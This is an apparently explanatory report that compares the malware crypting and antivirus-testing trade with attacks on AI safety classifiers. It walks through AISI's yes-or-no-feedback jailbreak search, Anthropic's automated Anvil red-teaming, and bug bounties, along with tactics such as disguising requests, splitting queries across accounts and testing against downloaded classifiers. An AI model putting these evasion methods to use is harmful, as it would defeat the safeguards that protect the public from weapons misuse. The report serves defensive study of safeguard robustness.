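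According to court filings quoted in The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, the FBI found that members of the Ryuk ransomware group used Cryptor.biz, one of the seized crypting sites, and that one of Ryuk's developers had accounts at several counter-antivirus and crypting services. The FBI also connected Cryptor.biz with at least 37 other investigations in 29 of its field offices. These figures are for the crypting site, but they suggest that many separate criminal groups can depend on a few suppliers.

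According to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, the Dutch police closed AVCheck and set up a fake login page to confront and warn its users, and the investigation produced evidence about both the users and the administrators. A shared testing service is convenient for criminals, but it puts evidence about all of them in one place, a risk that an author avoids by testing on a spare computer at home.

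In January 2026, Dutch military police arrested a 33-year-old man at Schiphol airport on suspicion of running AVCheck. He had been living in the United Arab Emirates. Hackread's *Dutch Police Arrest 33-Year-Old Suspect Linked to AVCheck Malware Network* reports that data from the seized servers led investigators to him and to two Amsterdam companies that allegedly helped him.

This time criminals did switch to other scanners with similar features, according to eSentire, and The Hacker News (2025) lists five of them. Nobody has published a count of how many switched, so the two closures are hard to compare. Taking down a service probably interrupts testing and yields evidence, but it probably doesn't stop people from testing for long while antivirus products remain on sale.

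### How long a detection lasts

Once a vendor obtains a malicious file, the simplest remedy is a signature, a pattern that identifies that file or others like it. Crypting makes signatures go out of date quickly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) described the trade in crypting in a September advisory. A crypting program encrypts the malware and attaches a small piece of unencrypted code, called a stub, which decrypts and starts the malware on the victim's computer. Each run of the crypting program can use a new key or rewrite the code, so one malicious program can become hundreds of files with different signatures.

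Many sellers promise to crypt a file again once antivirus products detect it. According to the advisory, criminals may already be using another version by the time vendors have shared a detection. In the extreme case, each victim gets a unique file. An exact signature of that file is useless because the file has already been used and won't be sent to anyone else.

Counting never-before-seen files therefore exaggerates how much malware changes. If a criminal makes 300 crypted copies of one program, an exact-match system counts them as 300 new files. A detector that recognises the stub, or the program once it is decrypted, may need only one pattern to catch them all. This may be why the classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained held up well on ordinary malware for 12 weeks, while a signature for a single crypted file can stop being useful much sooner.

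Crypting costs more than testing, though neither is expensive for a criminal business.

| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| Scan4You, one scan | $0.15 |
| Scan4You, 100,000 scans | $30 a month |
| One automated crypt, 2026 | From $25 |
| PureCrypter, a crypting program, 2025 | $159 for three months, $799 for life |

Researchers can easily miss this kind of decay when they measure a detector's accuracy. They commonly collect several years of files, shuffle them, train on most of them and test on the rest. The detector then trains on files from the same months as the test files, and even from later months, which no real product could do.

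Suppose a detector catches 98% of malware disguised in ways it has trained on and 50% of the rest, and each month another 10% of malware switches to a new disguise. Splitting the files at random into training and test sets would put nearly every disguise in the training data and give a detection rate of about 98%. Training on older files and testing on later ones would instead give 93% in the first month, 84% in the third and 69% in the sixth, an average of 81% over the half-year. An operator who retrained every month could stay near 93%. Operators can use the monthly figures to decide how often to retrain, which they couldn't do with a single accuracy figure.

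### Checks that an offline copy doesn't contain

Vendors have responded by moving part of the decision off the customer's computer. The installed program sends a file's fingerprint or a web address to the vendor's server, which checks it against current records and returns a verdict. The Australian advisory recommends switching on one form of this, reputation checking, which flags files from untrusted sources. Reputation checking can catch single-use malware because a file that no other customer has had is suspicious for that reason alone. But new legitimate software is also rare, so blocking every rare file would cause many false alarms.

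When an antivirus product uses cloud checks, malware authors can test the whole product only by connecting to the internet, which lets the vendor see the test. Testing offline is private but covers only the part of the product that runs locally. Scan4You ran its file scans offline and its address checks online, and the address checks exposed its customers.

There is some evidence that private scans overstated how well malware evaded real defences. The makers of PureCrypter advertised it as "fully undetected" based on AVCheck results, but eSentire found that several products on VirusTotal detected it. AVCheck's copies may have lacked some of the checks in the full products, or vendors may have obtained samples after the AVCheck scans. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but in either case customers had bought less protection from detection than they thought.

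AVCheck also described itself as a "scantime" checker, meaning that it examined files without running them. Many antivirus products now also monitor programs while they run. A crypted program has to decrypt itself in memory before it can do anything, which removes its disguise, so the Australian advisory recommends that organisations scan memory and look for suspicious behaviour instead of relying on files alone. The actions needed to steal passwords or encrypt a company's documents are harder to vary than the contents of a file.

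Malware authors have also adapted to behavioural monitoring. Some crypting programs check whether they are running in a virtual machine, where an analyst may be watching, and if so they stop or run only harmless code. Others wait before doing anything, since the inspection might end first. PureCrypter's developers added a way around a security feature in a recent release of Windows 11. Criminals can also buy a product that monitors behaviour and test against it in a laboratory, as they can with one that scans files. Monitoring behaviour makes a detector harder to fool, but the vendor can see the testing only when checks run on its server.

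### Private tests of AI safeguards

When a model and its classifier run only on an AI company's servers, attackers can't buy a copy to test privately, so the company can record their trial and error. Antivirus vendors had to work to get even part of this advantage. The records are only useful if someone examines them, though. Trend Micro could block addresses early because it had identified which requests came from Scan4You, and an AI company has to identify attackers among a far larger number of ordinary users.

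AI companies also have less time to respond than antivirus vendors do. Malware authors can test their code well before they use it. The retail hackers spread their tests over two weeks before they attacked, and a vendor who spots such tests may still prevent the attack. With a chatbot, the first query that gets through may return the dangerous answer. Early warning is more useful when the attacker needs many answers or first tries a jailbreak on a milder question, because the company then has a chance to act between the first success and the harm.

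Moving from scanning files to watching behaviour is roughly like moving from input classifiers to classifiers that read the exchange or the model's activations. A disguised request does nothing until the model interprets it, much as crypted malware does nothing until it decrypts itself. A filter that looks at that later stage doesn't need to recognise every disguise. The parallel fails if the attacker can get the model to encode its answer as well, because malware can't avoid acting on the victim's computer.

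Some developers release safety classifiers for anyone to download and run. This helps small companies that can't build their own, and it lets outside researchers find flaws. It also lets attackers run the classifier on their own computers, as malware authors do with antivirus products. They can send it any number of queries without alerting anyone, read its exact scores, and study its internal workings. If a product uses the released classifier unchanged, an input that passes the attacker's copy will also pass the product's filter, though the attacker still has to find out whether the model behind the filter gives a useful answer.

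A company can remove much of this benefit by making its deployed filter differ from the public one. How much depends on how often an evasion of one filter also works on the other, which has varied widely in malware experiments. Evasions of Hidost carried over to PDFrate for 78% of files, but AMG's strategy against EMBER carried over to commercial products for only 2.31%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 78% chance per attempt would need about 1.3 queries to the deployed filter on average and would be flagged 0.3 times. At 2.31%, the attacker would need about 43 queries and be flagged 42 times. An attacker without a private copy would be flagged 99 times on average by a filter that stops 99% of attempts, so even the poorer substitute would cut the number of flags by more than half.

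The differences have to affect which inputs get through. Changing only the threshold may not be enough, because an attacker who can see scores on their own machine can keep changing an input until it passes by a wide margin. A separately trained second classifier on the company's server is closer to the reputation checks antivirus vendors used. The attacker can prepare in private but has to send at least some queries to find out whether the preparation worked.

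Updates also work less well for a released classifier. When an AI company retrains a filter on its own server, the new version replaces the old one, which attackers can no longer query. A better version of an open classifier protects only the products that install it. An attacker can keep testing against the old version in private and use the results on products that haven't updated.

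## Automated attacks on the safeguards of language models

An attacker who can't get a private copy of a classifier has to learn from which queries it blocks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) presents an automated attack developed by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI companies' safeguards. The attack used only yes-or-no feedback to produce universal jailbreaks against classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI. The study is the most direct public test so far of how a deployed safety classifier holds up against an attacker who learns from its responses.

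### Yes-or-no feedback against two commercial systems

Davies and colleagues tested the Anthropic classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse on 27 November 2025, and the OpenAI input classifier that screened biology requests to GPT-5 on 6 and 7 November. They searched for jailbreaks by sending queries to each model and recording only whether the system blocked them. They then tried each jailbreak on long biology questions that they had not used in the search, and graded the answers for specific technical details.

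| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | About 660,000 | About 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average with simple follow-up prompting | 68% | – |
| Best with simple follow-up prompting | 80.4% | – |

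The averages leave out attempts that returned nothing, so an attacker's average over all attempts would be lower. The best-of-50 scores show what a persistent attacker could extract, but the researchers had a marking scheme to pick the best answer. Someone without training in biology might not know which of 50 answers to trust. The scores for the two companies aren't comparable because the researchers used different questions for each.

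Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty. People in an earlier public trial of its classifiers had found only one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. The jailbreak works on questions the search never used, so an attacker pays for the search once, and a $330 search costs $3.30 per question when spread over 100 questions.

Randomly generated text never succeeded, even against a much weaker classifier that the researchers made by prompting GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Their attack beat that classifier in 25,000 to 30,000 queries in each of three runs, and a simplified version took about five times as long. Feedback seems to have mattered more here than in Dang and colleagues' malware experiments, where a search that did not learn from blocks also succeeded against the detectors' normal settings.

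The search took 22 to 32 times as many queries against the stronger commercial classifiers as against the small one. But a query to Anthropic's system cost a twentieth of a cent, so almost anyone could afford the whole search. The attacker also needed little information. Each query revealed at most one bit, so the search obtained at most 660,000 bits, or about 80 kilobytes, from Anthropic's classifiers.

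Davies and colleagues also had the advantage of attacking the defence one layer at a time. They got past the models' own refusals with a jailbreak that a person had already found, so the automated search had to beat only the classifier. Beating two checks separately takes far fewer tries than beating both at once.

Of the earlier automated attacks that Davies and colleagues discuss, only two targeted classifiers. One comes from *STACK* (2025), in which McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues attacked pipelines that combine several safeguards. According to Davies and colleagues, both methods learn from a set of questions of varying difficulty, so they work only if some of those questions get through. Most of the biology questions never got through the two commercial systems, so these methods would have been little better than guessing.

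### What the $330 leaves out

The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they acknowledge that repeated flags would probably have gotten ordinary accounts banned. If Anthropic's classifiers flagged even one query in ten, the search drew 66,000 flags. If the company closed each account after 50 flags, an attacker would have needed about 1,300 accounts, which could easily cost more than the queries did. The search was also conspicuously fast. If the attack on OpenAI's classifier ran only on the two dates the researchers give, it sent more than four queries a second around the clock.

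The $330 figure also omits labour, which is a large cost. Developing the attack took months. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, reports that a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help from its inventors. A few weeks of such a researcher's pay would come to far more than $330. The published paper omits important details, and AISI watched experienced engineers try to build the attack from it alone to check that this would take substantial further research.

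Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop people with modest skills and small budgets, and such people couldn't have carried out this attack in early 2026. But most of the labour only has to be done once. Once somebody has a working program, adapting it to a new classifier may take only some adjustment and a few hundred dollars. Its owner could then sell the results, much as Scan4You sold malware testing to people who couldn't have set it up themselves.

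The attack also wasn't fully automated, because a person had found the jailbreak that got past the models' own refusals. AISI considers this a minor gap, since such jailbreaks are much easier to find than ways past the classifiers. That was probably true of the models in the study, but a model trained to refuse more reliably would take more work to attack, and the query counts don't measure how much more.

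The researchers assumed that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, and they didn't test classifiers with a large random element. The results also cover only one version of each system, so they don't show how long a jailbreak would keep working on a live service, or what a second search would cost after the company retrained its filter.

AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced it and developed specific countermeasures. AISI argues that improving the classifiers alone is unlikely to be enough, because the attack is a general search method and doesn't depend on a particular mistake that a company could correct. The attack's success against two separately built systems supports this. But repeated retraining did make Tong and colleagues' malware detectors almost immune to one search method. Finding out whether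 the same is true of safety classifiers would take repeated attacks on repeatedly retrained filters. AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, which would look for the search in the traffic as a whole.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Davies and colleagues warn that testing with weak attacks can give defenders "a false sense of confidence". Citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, they describe how most stronger automated attacks work in a loop of trying something, scoring the result, keeping what worked and trying again. A fixed list of old jailbreaks can't do this, so a filter may do very well against the list and much worse against an attacker who adapts.

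*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a large test of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, in June 2026. The test used HackAgent, an open-source toolkit in which one model attacks another. The toolkit scores the target's responses, so the attacker gets more than yes-or-no feedback. The researchers, from the AI Security Lab at the institute AI4I, tested 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories with four families of attack. Three other models then voted on whether each apparent success was real.

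Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both resisted most of the attacks in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026). The laboratory's page for the study reports that fixed disguises had almost stopped working, and that most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several tries. A test that used only fixed disguises would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

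Even the adaptive attacks in this test were limited to a small number of attempts. The researchers made hundreds of thousands of attempts in total, but only about 25 to 130 per request, divided among two models and four kinds of attack. AISI's attack used 660,000 queries to find a single jailbreak. The low success rates are therefore good evidence about casual attackers with a free toolkit, but weak evidence about anyone prepared to search for longer. The success criterion was also different, since three models voted on whether an answer was harmful, which does not establish that its technical details are right.

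### Anvil against human testers

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would match all its bug bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October. It compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. In 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, the system found a more serious jailbreak than the best human submission, and in the other it tied. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

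Anthropic published more details in November and named the system Anvil. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), summarises them. Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel, and each session adjusts its next message to the target's last response. Researchers can give it starting ideas. Anthropic tested it on biology, on cybersecurity, and on extracting model reasoning that is normally hidden from users.

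| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, eight questions | 430 hours over more than seven weeks in one bounty: a serious jailbreak for one question, weaker ones for three | At least as good as the best human result in all 24 combinations, within 48 hours |
| Cybersecurity, 24 combinations of task and model | Tried 22, reported success in 11; two met Anthropic's strict definition | Succeeded in all 24, in 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
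| Hidden reasoning, first serious leak | About 102,200 requests | 435 requests |

Comparing hours is somewhat misleading because Anvil's 48 hours are elapsed time, during which many copies of Claude may be running, while the 430 hours are the testers' combined working time. The number of requests is a better measure, but the figure of 435 comes from a single first success and may partly reflect luck. Anvil's results across tasks are more reliable evidence. It had succeeded on at least 38 of its 76 target tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the human testers needed for their first serious leak. Anvil's worst leaks were about as serious as the testers' worst leaks.

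The people in this comparison sent about 2.04 million requests in total, against Anvil's 132,000, so they weren't simply typing by hand either. 凤凰网 also reports that they took more than 27 hours to find their first serious leak. If that is the same leak, they sent more than one request a second and must have used scripts. Anvil's advantage was that it chose better requests.

Some of that advantage may have come from better feedback. According to the article, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's previous automated system, which had no tools for probing the classifier's scores, completed 75 with a similar budget. Anvil also had new tools for exploring more complex strategies, so the difference can't all be due to the scores. But an outsider who ran the same program with only yes-or-no feedback would probably do worse than Anthropic did.

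Anthropic's definition of success also affects the comparison. Its staff rejected nine of the eleven cybersecurity successes that the experts reported, because the experts had used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the attack code. This rule makes sense for testing a single classifier, but a real attacker has no reason to follow it and would presumably use the guarded model only for the steps that a less restricted one couldn't manage. If the rejected successes are counted, the experts succeeded in half of the combinations they tried.

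People also had a wider range of ideas. Anthropic sampled both sides' biology attacks and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies. Both sides used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. Anvil was usually better at carrying out the shared strategies, with higher average scores on 21 of the 30. Its own six also had a higher median score than the 18 that only people used (0.65 compared with 0.38). But a company that relied on Anvil alone would have missed a third of the strategies, and a weak strategy may become strong when a classifier or a model changes.

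### Whether evasion spoils the answer

Getting past a classifier does little for an attacker if the jailbreak ruins the model's answer. In the AISI study, the jailbreak alone brought the average score against Anthropic's system to 25.5%, and simple follow-up prompting raised it to 68%. The model could therefore provide much of the detail missing from its first answers. Measuring how much the jailbreak lowered answer quality would require the same model's score on the same questions without safeguards.

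Anvil's cybersecurity tests are more informative on this point because the target model had to complete a whole attack in a simulated environment, which takes more than plausible text. In one benchmark, the model had to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine to run code of its own choosing. A badly confused model couldn't have done this, so a jailbreak evidently doesn't have to destroy a model's skill. But some of the skill may have come from Anvil, which is itself built from Claude and decided what to ask for.

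The safeguards raised the number of messages needed for most tasks from between 100 and 1,000 to between 1,000 and 10,000. The largest increase was 28-fold. Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task on the hardest benchmark. The extra messages might turn an afternoon's work into several weeks' work for a person, but they are much less of an obstacle for a program, as long as its account isn't closed.

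### Measuring the same repair in two ways

Anthropic also used Anvil to compare successive versions of the classifiers that stop models from revealing their hidden reasoning. For each version, it counted how many requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions had produced a serious leak.

| Model | Requests needed, early version | Requests needed, current version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
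| Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 | 3.4 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 | 3.0 times |

The company also replayed a fixed set of old attacks. As the safeguards improved, the share that the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. This is a nearly 80-fold improvement, compared with about threefold when measured by request counts. The replays measure how well the classifiers stop people who copy a known jailbreak, while the request counts measure how much longer an attacker will take to find a new one.

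After the updates, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning on live traffic fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5, and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic notes that it introduced other protections over the same period, so the classifiers can't account for the whole decline. One explanation for the large fall on Fable 5.1 is that most real attackers were reusing known methods. If so, a determined attacker with something like Anvil could still get past the classifiers after a few thousand requests.

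These results bear on AISI's argument that better classifiers won't be enough. Retraining did help against an attacker who adapts, and tripling the number of requests an attack needs matters if the company limits how many requests or flags an account can have. But if each round of retraining only triples that number, it would take about six rounds to raise it from 1,000 to AISI's 660,000, and AISI's attack showed that 660,000 requests can be affordable.

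### Whether these systems remove the skill barrier

AISI's attack took unusual expertise to build. Anvil relies on a model for much of that expertise, which suggests that an attacker could eventually need little more than access to a capable model. Anthropic found that Anvil usually broke through more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model, so these attacks will improve as AI does, even if attackers have no new ideas.

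For now, the attacking model's own safeguards limit these attacks. When Anthropic left them on, they blocked as many as 97% of Anvil's sessions, usually at the first request. An outsider therefore can't simply ask Claude to attack Claude's safeguards. They would have to jailbreak the attacking model first, which takes the skill that the system was supposed to replace, or use a model without effective safeguards.

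Unguarded models are easy to get. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, tested a version of Google's downloadable Gemma 4 12B from which somebody had removed the tendency to refuse. Graders judged that it gave harmful help in 470 of 663 cases, compared with 26 for the official release. It would presumably not refuse to attack a classifier, but it is a small model, and Anvil's results depended on a strong one. The difficulty of automating these attacks therefore depends mostly on how capable the best unguarded models are, which a company can only partly control by protecting its own models.

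AISI's attack and Anvil also require different resources. AISI's attack needed a lot of research and then an enormous number of very cheap queries, which makes it hard to hide from a company that counts flags. Anvil needs a strong model but far fewer queries, sometimes only hundreds, and an attack that small is much easier to divide among a few accounts. An outsider using something like Anvil would probably be harder to notice than one using an attack like AISI's.

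### What defenders gain by searching first

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic built Anvil because developers have only hours or days to test a model before release, while attackers may spend weeks or months looking for weaknesses afterward. A 48-hour search can fit into that period, unlike a seven-week bounty. Anthropic shortened the work further with a set of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had succeeded before. Testing a new classifier with this set took three hours instead of about a day and still produced the same ranking of classifier versions.

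The developer also searches for attacks under better conditions than any outsider. It can read the classifier's scores, switch off the attacking model's safeguards, and trigger any number of flags without losing an account. It can then train the next classifier on the attacks it finds. These advantages are largest before release, when outside attackers haven't started.

Automated attacks can't guarantee that a filter is secure. An attacker needs only one serious weakness, so the developer has to find and repair nearly all of them, and the 18 strategies that Anvil missed show that a single search method can miss weaknesses. After finding a jailbreak, the developer still has to retrain the filter to stop it without blocking too many harmless requests, which may be harder to automate than the search.

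Inspired by Anvil, Skye and Eam tried to automate a similar repair. They gave GPT 6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, 12 hours to restore the altered Gemma's safety by training it on examples that GPT 6.1 Sol wrote. On questions held back for the final test, the repaired Gemma gave harmful help in one case out of 663, down from 470 before the repair and fewer than Google's official release. But refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 25 in 348, or about 7%, above the researchers' five-point limit. The test also used a fixed list of questions, and nobody searched for a way around the repair. Failure rates measured this way tend to rise once an attacker adapts.

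Defenders can also run a search themselves to learn what one looks like. More than 84% of Anvil's sessions contained at least five consecutive attempts to probe the limits of what the classifier would allow. Each request might look unremarkable alone, and only someone who reads them together would see the pattern. Anthropic has begun to sell tools for detecting such patterns. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a product, released for public testing in November 2026, that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

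## Human red-teaming and bug bounties against AI safeguards

Before Anthropic had Anvil, it relied on people to attack its classifiers. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses, and a bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic has run several bounties since its first classifiers, and government and independent testers have also attacked other companies' safeguards. The questions, the prizes and the definition of success have kept changing, so it is hard to tell from these trials whether filters are getting harder to break.

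### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the system that Anthropic tested in its first bounty. The developers began with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what the filter should block and allow. Under the chemical-weapons version, for example, the filter should allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block help with purifying restricted chemicals.

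A language model without refusal training then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers multiplied these examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them with known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks and added a large pool of harmless text to keep false positives down. They then trained one language model to judge requests and another to judge answers. The answer classifier estimates after each token (a word or word fragment) whether the whole answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

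Building a filter from written rules and generated examples is useful when users rarely report what it misses, because the developers can cover a new danger without waiting for real attacks. But the filter covers only the subjects in its rules, which in the first bounty were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In these trials, a "universal" jailbreak is therefore one that works across that field, but not necessarily on other subjects.

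### The first bounty

About 800 people applied to Anthropic's bug bounty, and Anthropic invited 405. Roughly 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants tried to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half the average score of an unguarded model's answers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

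Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The commonly quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from this estimate. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five.

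One report that looked like a complete success relied on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Many of the other strong reports exploited the grading. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored well because they included so much material.

This result needs a large qualification because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. That rate is far too high for a commercial product, and a filter that refuses so much ought to be hard to get past.

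The absence of a universal jailbreak also matters less if attackers cooperate. Four reports met the half-detail standard on even the most resistant question, so testers who pooled their methods could have got answers to all ten at that standard. Sharma and colleagues combined each person's reports and found that nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, but they didn't combine reports from different people.

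Thousands of hours without a success also don't rule out many successes later. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a steady rate per hour, then finding none in 4,720 hours is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as about one every 1,600 hours. A hundred people would work 1,600 hours in two eight-hour days.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model in a demonstration with a series of levels. It reported that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed every level, and the trial produced one universal jailbreak. Participants could pass every level without a universal jailbreak by using a different trick for each question, as a real attacker could.

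The demonstration's filter was not necessarily weaker than the one in the bounty. If the true rate in both trials was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the bounty's testers would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none. The participants also differed. Anthropic had selected the bounty's testers partly for their experience, and the active ones spent an average of 26 hours each, compared with 11 in the demonstration.

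### Judging the whole exchange

Attackers of the original pair of classifiers had the model disguise its answers, and also scattered the parts of a request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two such disguises lowered the model's performance. On a set of difficult four-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the first disguise removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed most of it.

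The exchange classifier can catch both disguised answers and requests split into scattered pieces, because a split request becomes easier to recognise once the model starts putting it back together. Cunningham and colleagues achieved this without special training, by running their existing input classifier on the model's answers as well as the requests.

They compared four systems by the number of serious findings (attacks that answered more than five of eight questions) per thousand queries.

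| System | Queries | Serious findings | Per 1,000 queries | Live queries refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

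Replacing the output classifier with one that reads the whole exchange halved the rate of serious findings, but part of the gain may have come from the new classifier's larger size. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers are more robust.

The final system had the lowest rate of serious findings per query, but that rate is based on a single finding. If the system were as easy to break as the original pair, a result this good would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight serious findings in 993,000 queries. A gap that large between them and the original pair would occur by chance only about 4.5% of the time. Both calculations treat the findings as independent, which could overstate the evidence, since testers may build on one another's ideas.

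Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. This is less than half the effort of the first bounty, so it rules out less, and the true rate could be as high as one universal jailbreak every 580 hours. The one serious attack took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is the longest minimum time for any of the four systems, but the shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

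The refusal rate is more solid, because it comes from a month of live traffic. It also makes the robustness result more meaningful than the first bounty's, since people can use a filter that refuses one query in 2,000. But comparing that rate with the published first-generation system's 0.38% exaggerates the redesign's gains, because the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live queries, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it. The clearest improvement was in compute, since the final system needed about a fortieth as much as the first exchange classifier.

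### How long experts take

AISI's testers are specialists who attack many companies' models, so their times depend less on who happens to enter a bounty. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025, the only edition so far), the expert time needed to find a biological-misuse jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The testers still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried.

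In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, first author on AISI's study of automated attacks, said the time an expert needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in half a year. That is a large improvement, but 7 hours is still only one working day.

The figure probably doesn't apply to AI safeguards in general. In the same talk, one model was reported to take about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. That 30-fold difference within a single model is nearly as large as the improvement between models. Davies attributes the improvement to companies' effort and investment. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak, and capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

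AISI's 40-fold figure also compares just two models. The report describes rising times for certain models and kinds of request, so this pair probably shows one of the larger improvements. But AISI's testers presumably got better with practice, in which case the times understate how much harder the later model was to break than the earlier one.

### Tests of the models of 2026

In July 2026, two groups reached apparently opposite conclusions about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found universal jailbreaks that got the model to help with cyberattacks. According to Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*, they looked at least as severe as the one that had led to export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. Less than three weeks later, the research organisation FAR.AI published a comparison of four models under identical conditions, meant to find out how much an attacker would have to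 spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 held.

These findings can both be right. OpenAI may have repaired its filter in between, or AISI's testers may have tried harder or known more. A model that withstands attacks in one trial can fail in another in the same month. Because all four models faced the same test, FAR.AI's comparison is more useful for ranking them than for deciding whether any is secure.

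Companies publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) is a blog post about the September release of Claude Fable 5.1 and its system card. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful break occurred on the less capable fallback model, so a trial has to specify whether a harmful answer from the fallback counts as a success. Anthropic also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5.1, which makes it possible to measure directly how the filter affects honest users. The cyber safeguards lowered Fable's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points because they interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

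For the models of November 2026, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a 1.4% chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the OpenAI model and 12 on Google's.

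Gray Swan's rate of 1.4%, or 14 breaks per thousand attempts, is nearly 3,000 times the rate for Anthropic's final system in the earlier table. This ratio doesn't show how much better Anthropic's filter is, because the two rates measure different things. Gray Swan gives the chance that one attempt breaks a safeguard, whereas Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of attacks that worked on most of their questions by all the queries testers sent, including failed experiments.

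### What testers have that attackers don't, and the reverse

Bounty testers could keep querying after accumulating enough flags to put an ordinary user's account at risk. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from testers whose refusal rate was above 5%, so the 198,000 queries against the final system, which produced one serious finding, included at least 9,900 refusals. If each account were limited to 50 flags, that many refusals would have used up about 200 accounts.

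The testers also got help that attackers lack. Anthropic explained the first system's design to them, and for most of the programme it told them which of their answers had passed and let them try again. In later rounds it gave them sample questions with the marking schemes.

In other ways, a bounty understates what a determined attacker could do. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first bounty, or about $20 per hour of testing, which wouldn't attract many top security specialists for long. Testers could stop once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, because more detail earned them nothing. Anthropic later added a bonus for more detailed answers and raised the top prize to $35,000.

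A bounty with no winner mostly shows that its entrants didn't succeed with the time and tools they had. No tester in the two-stage system's bounty found a jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in full detail, but experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. In 2026, Anvil matched or beat the best human result on every question in a set of bounties.

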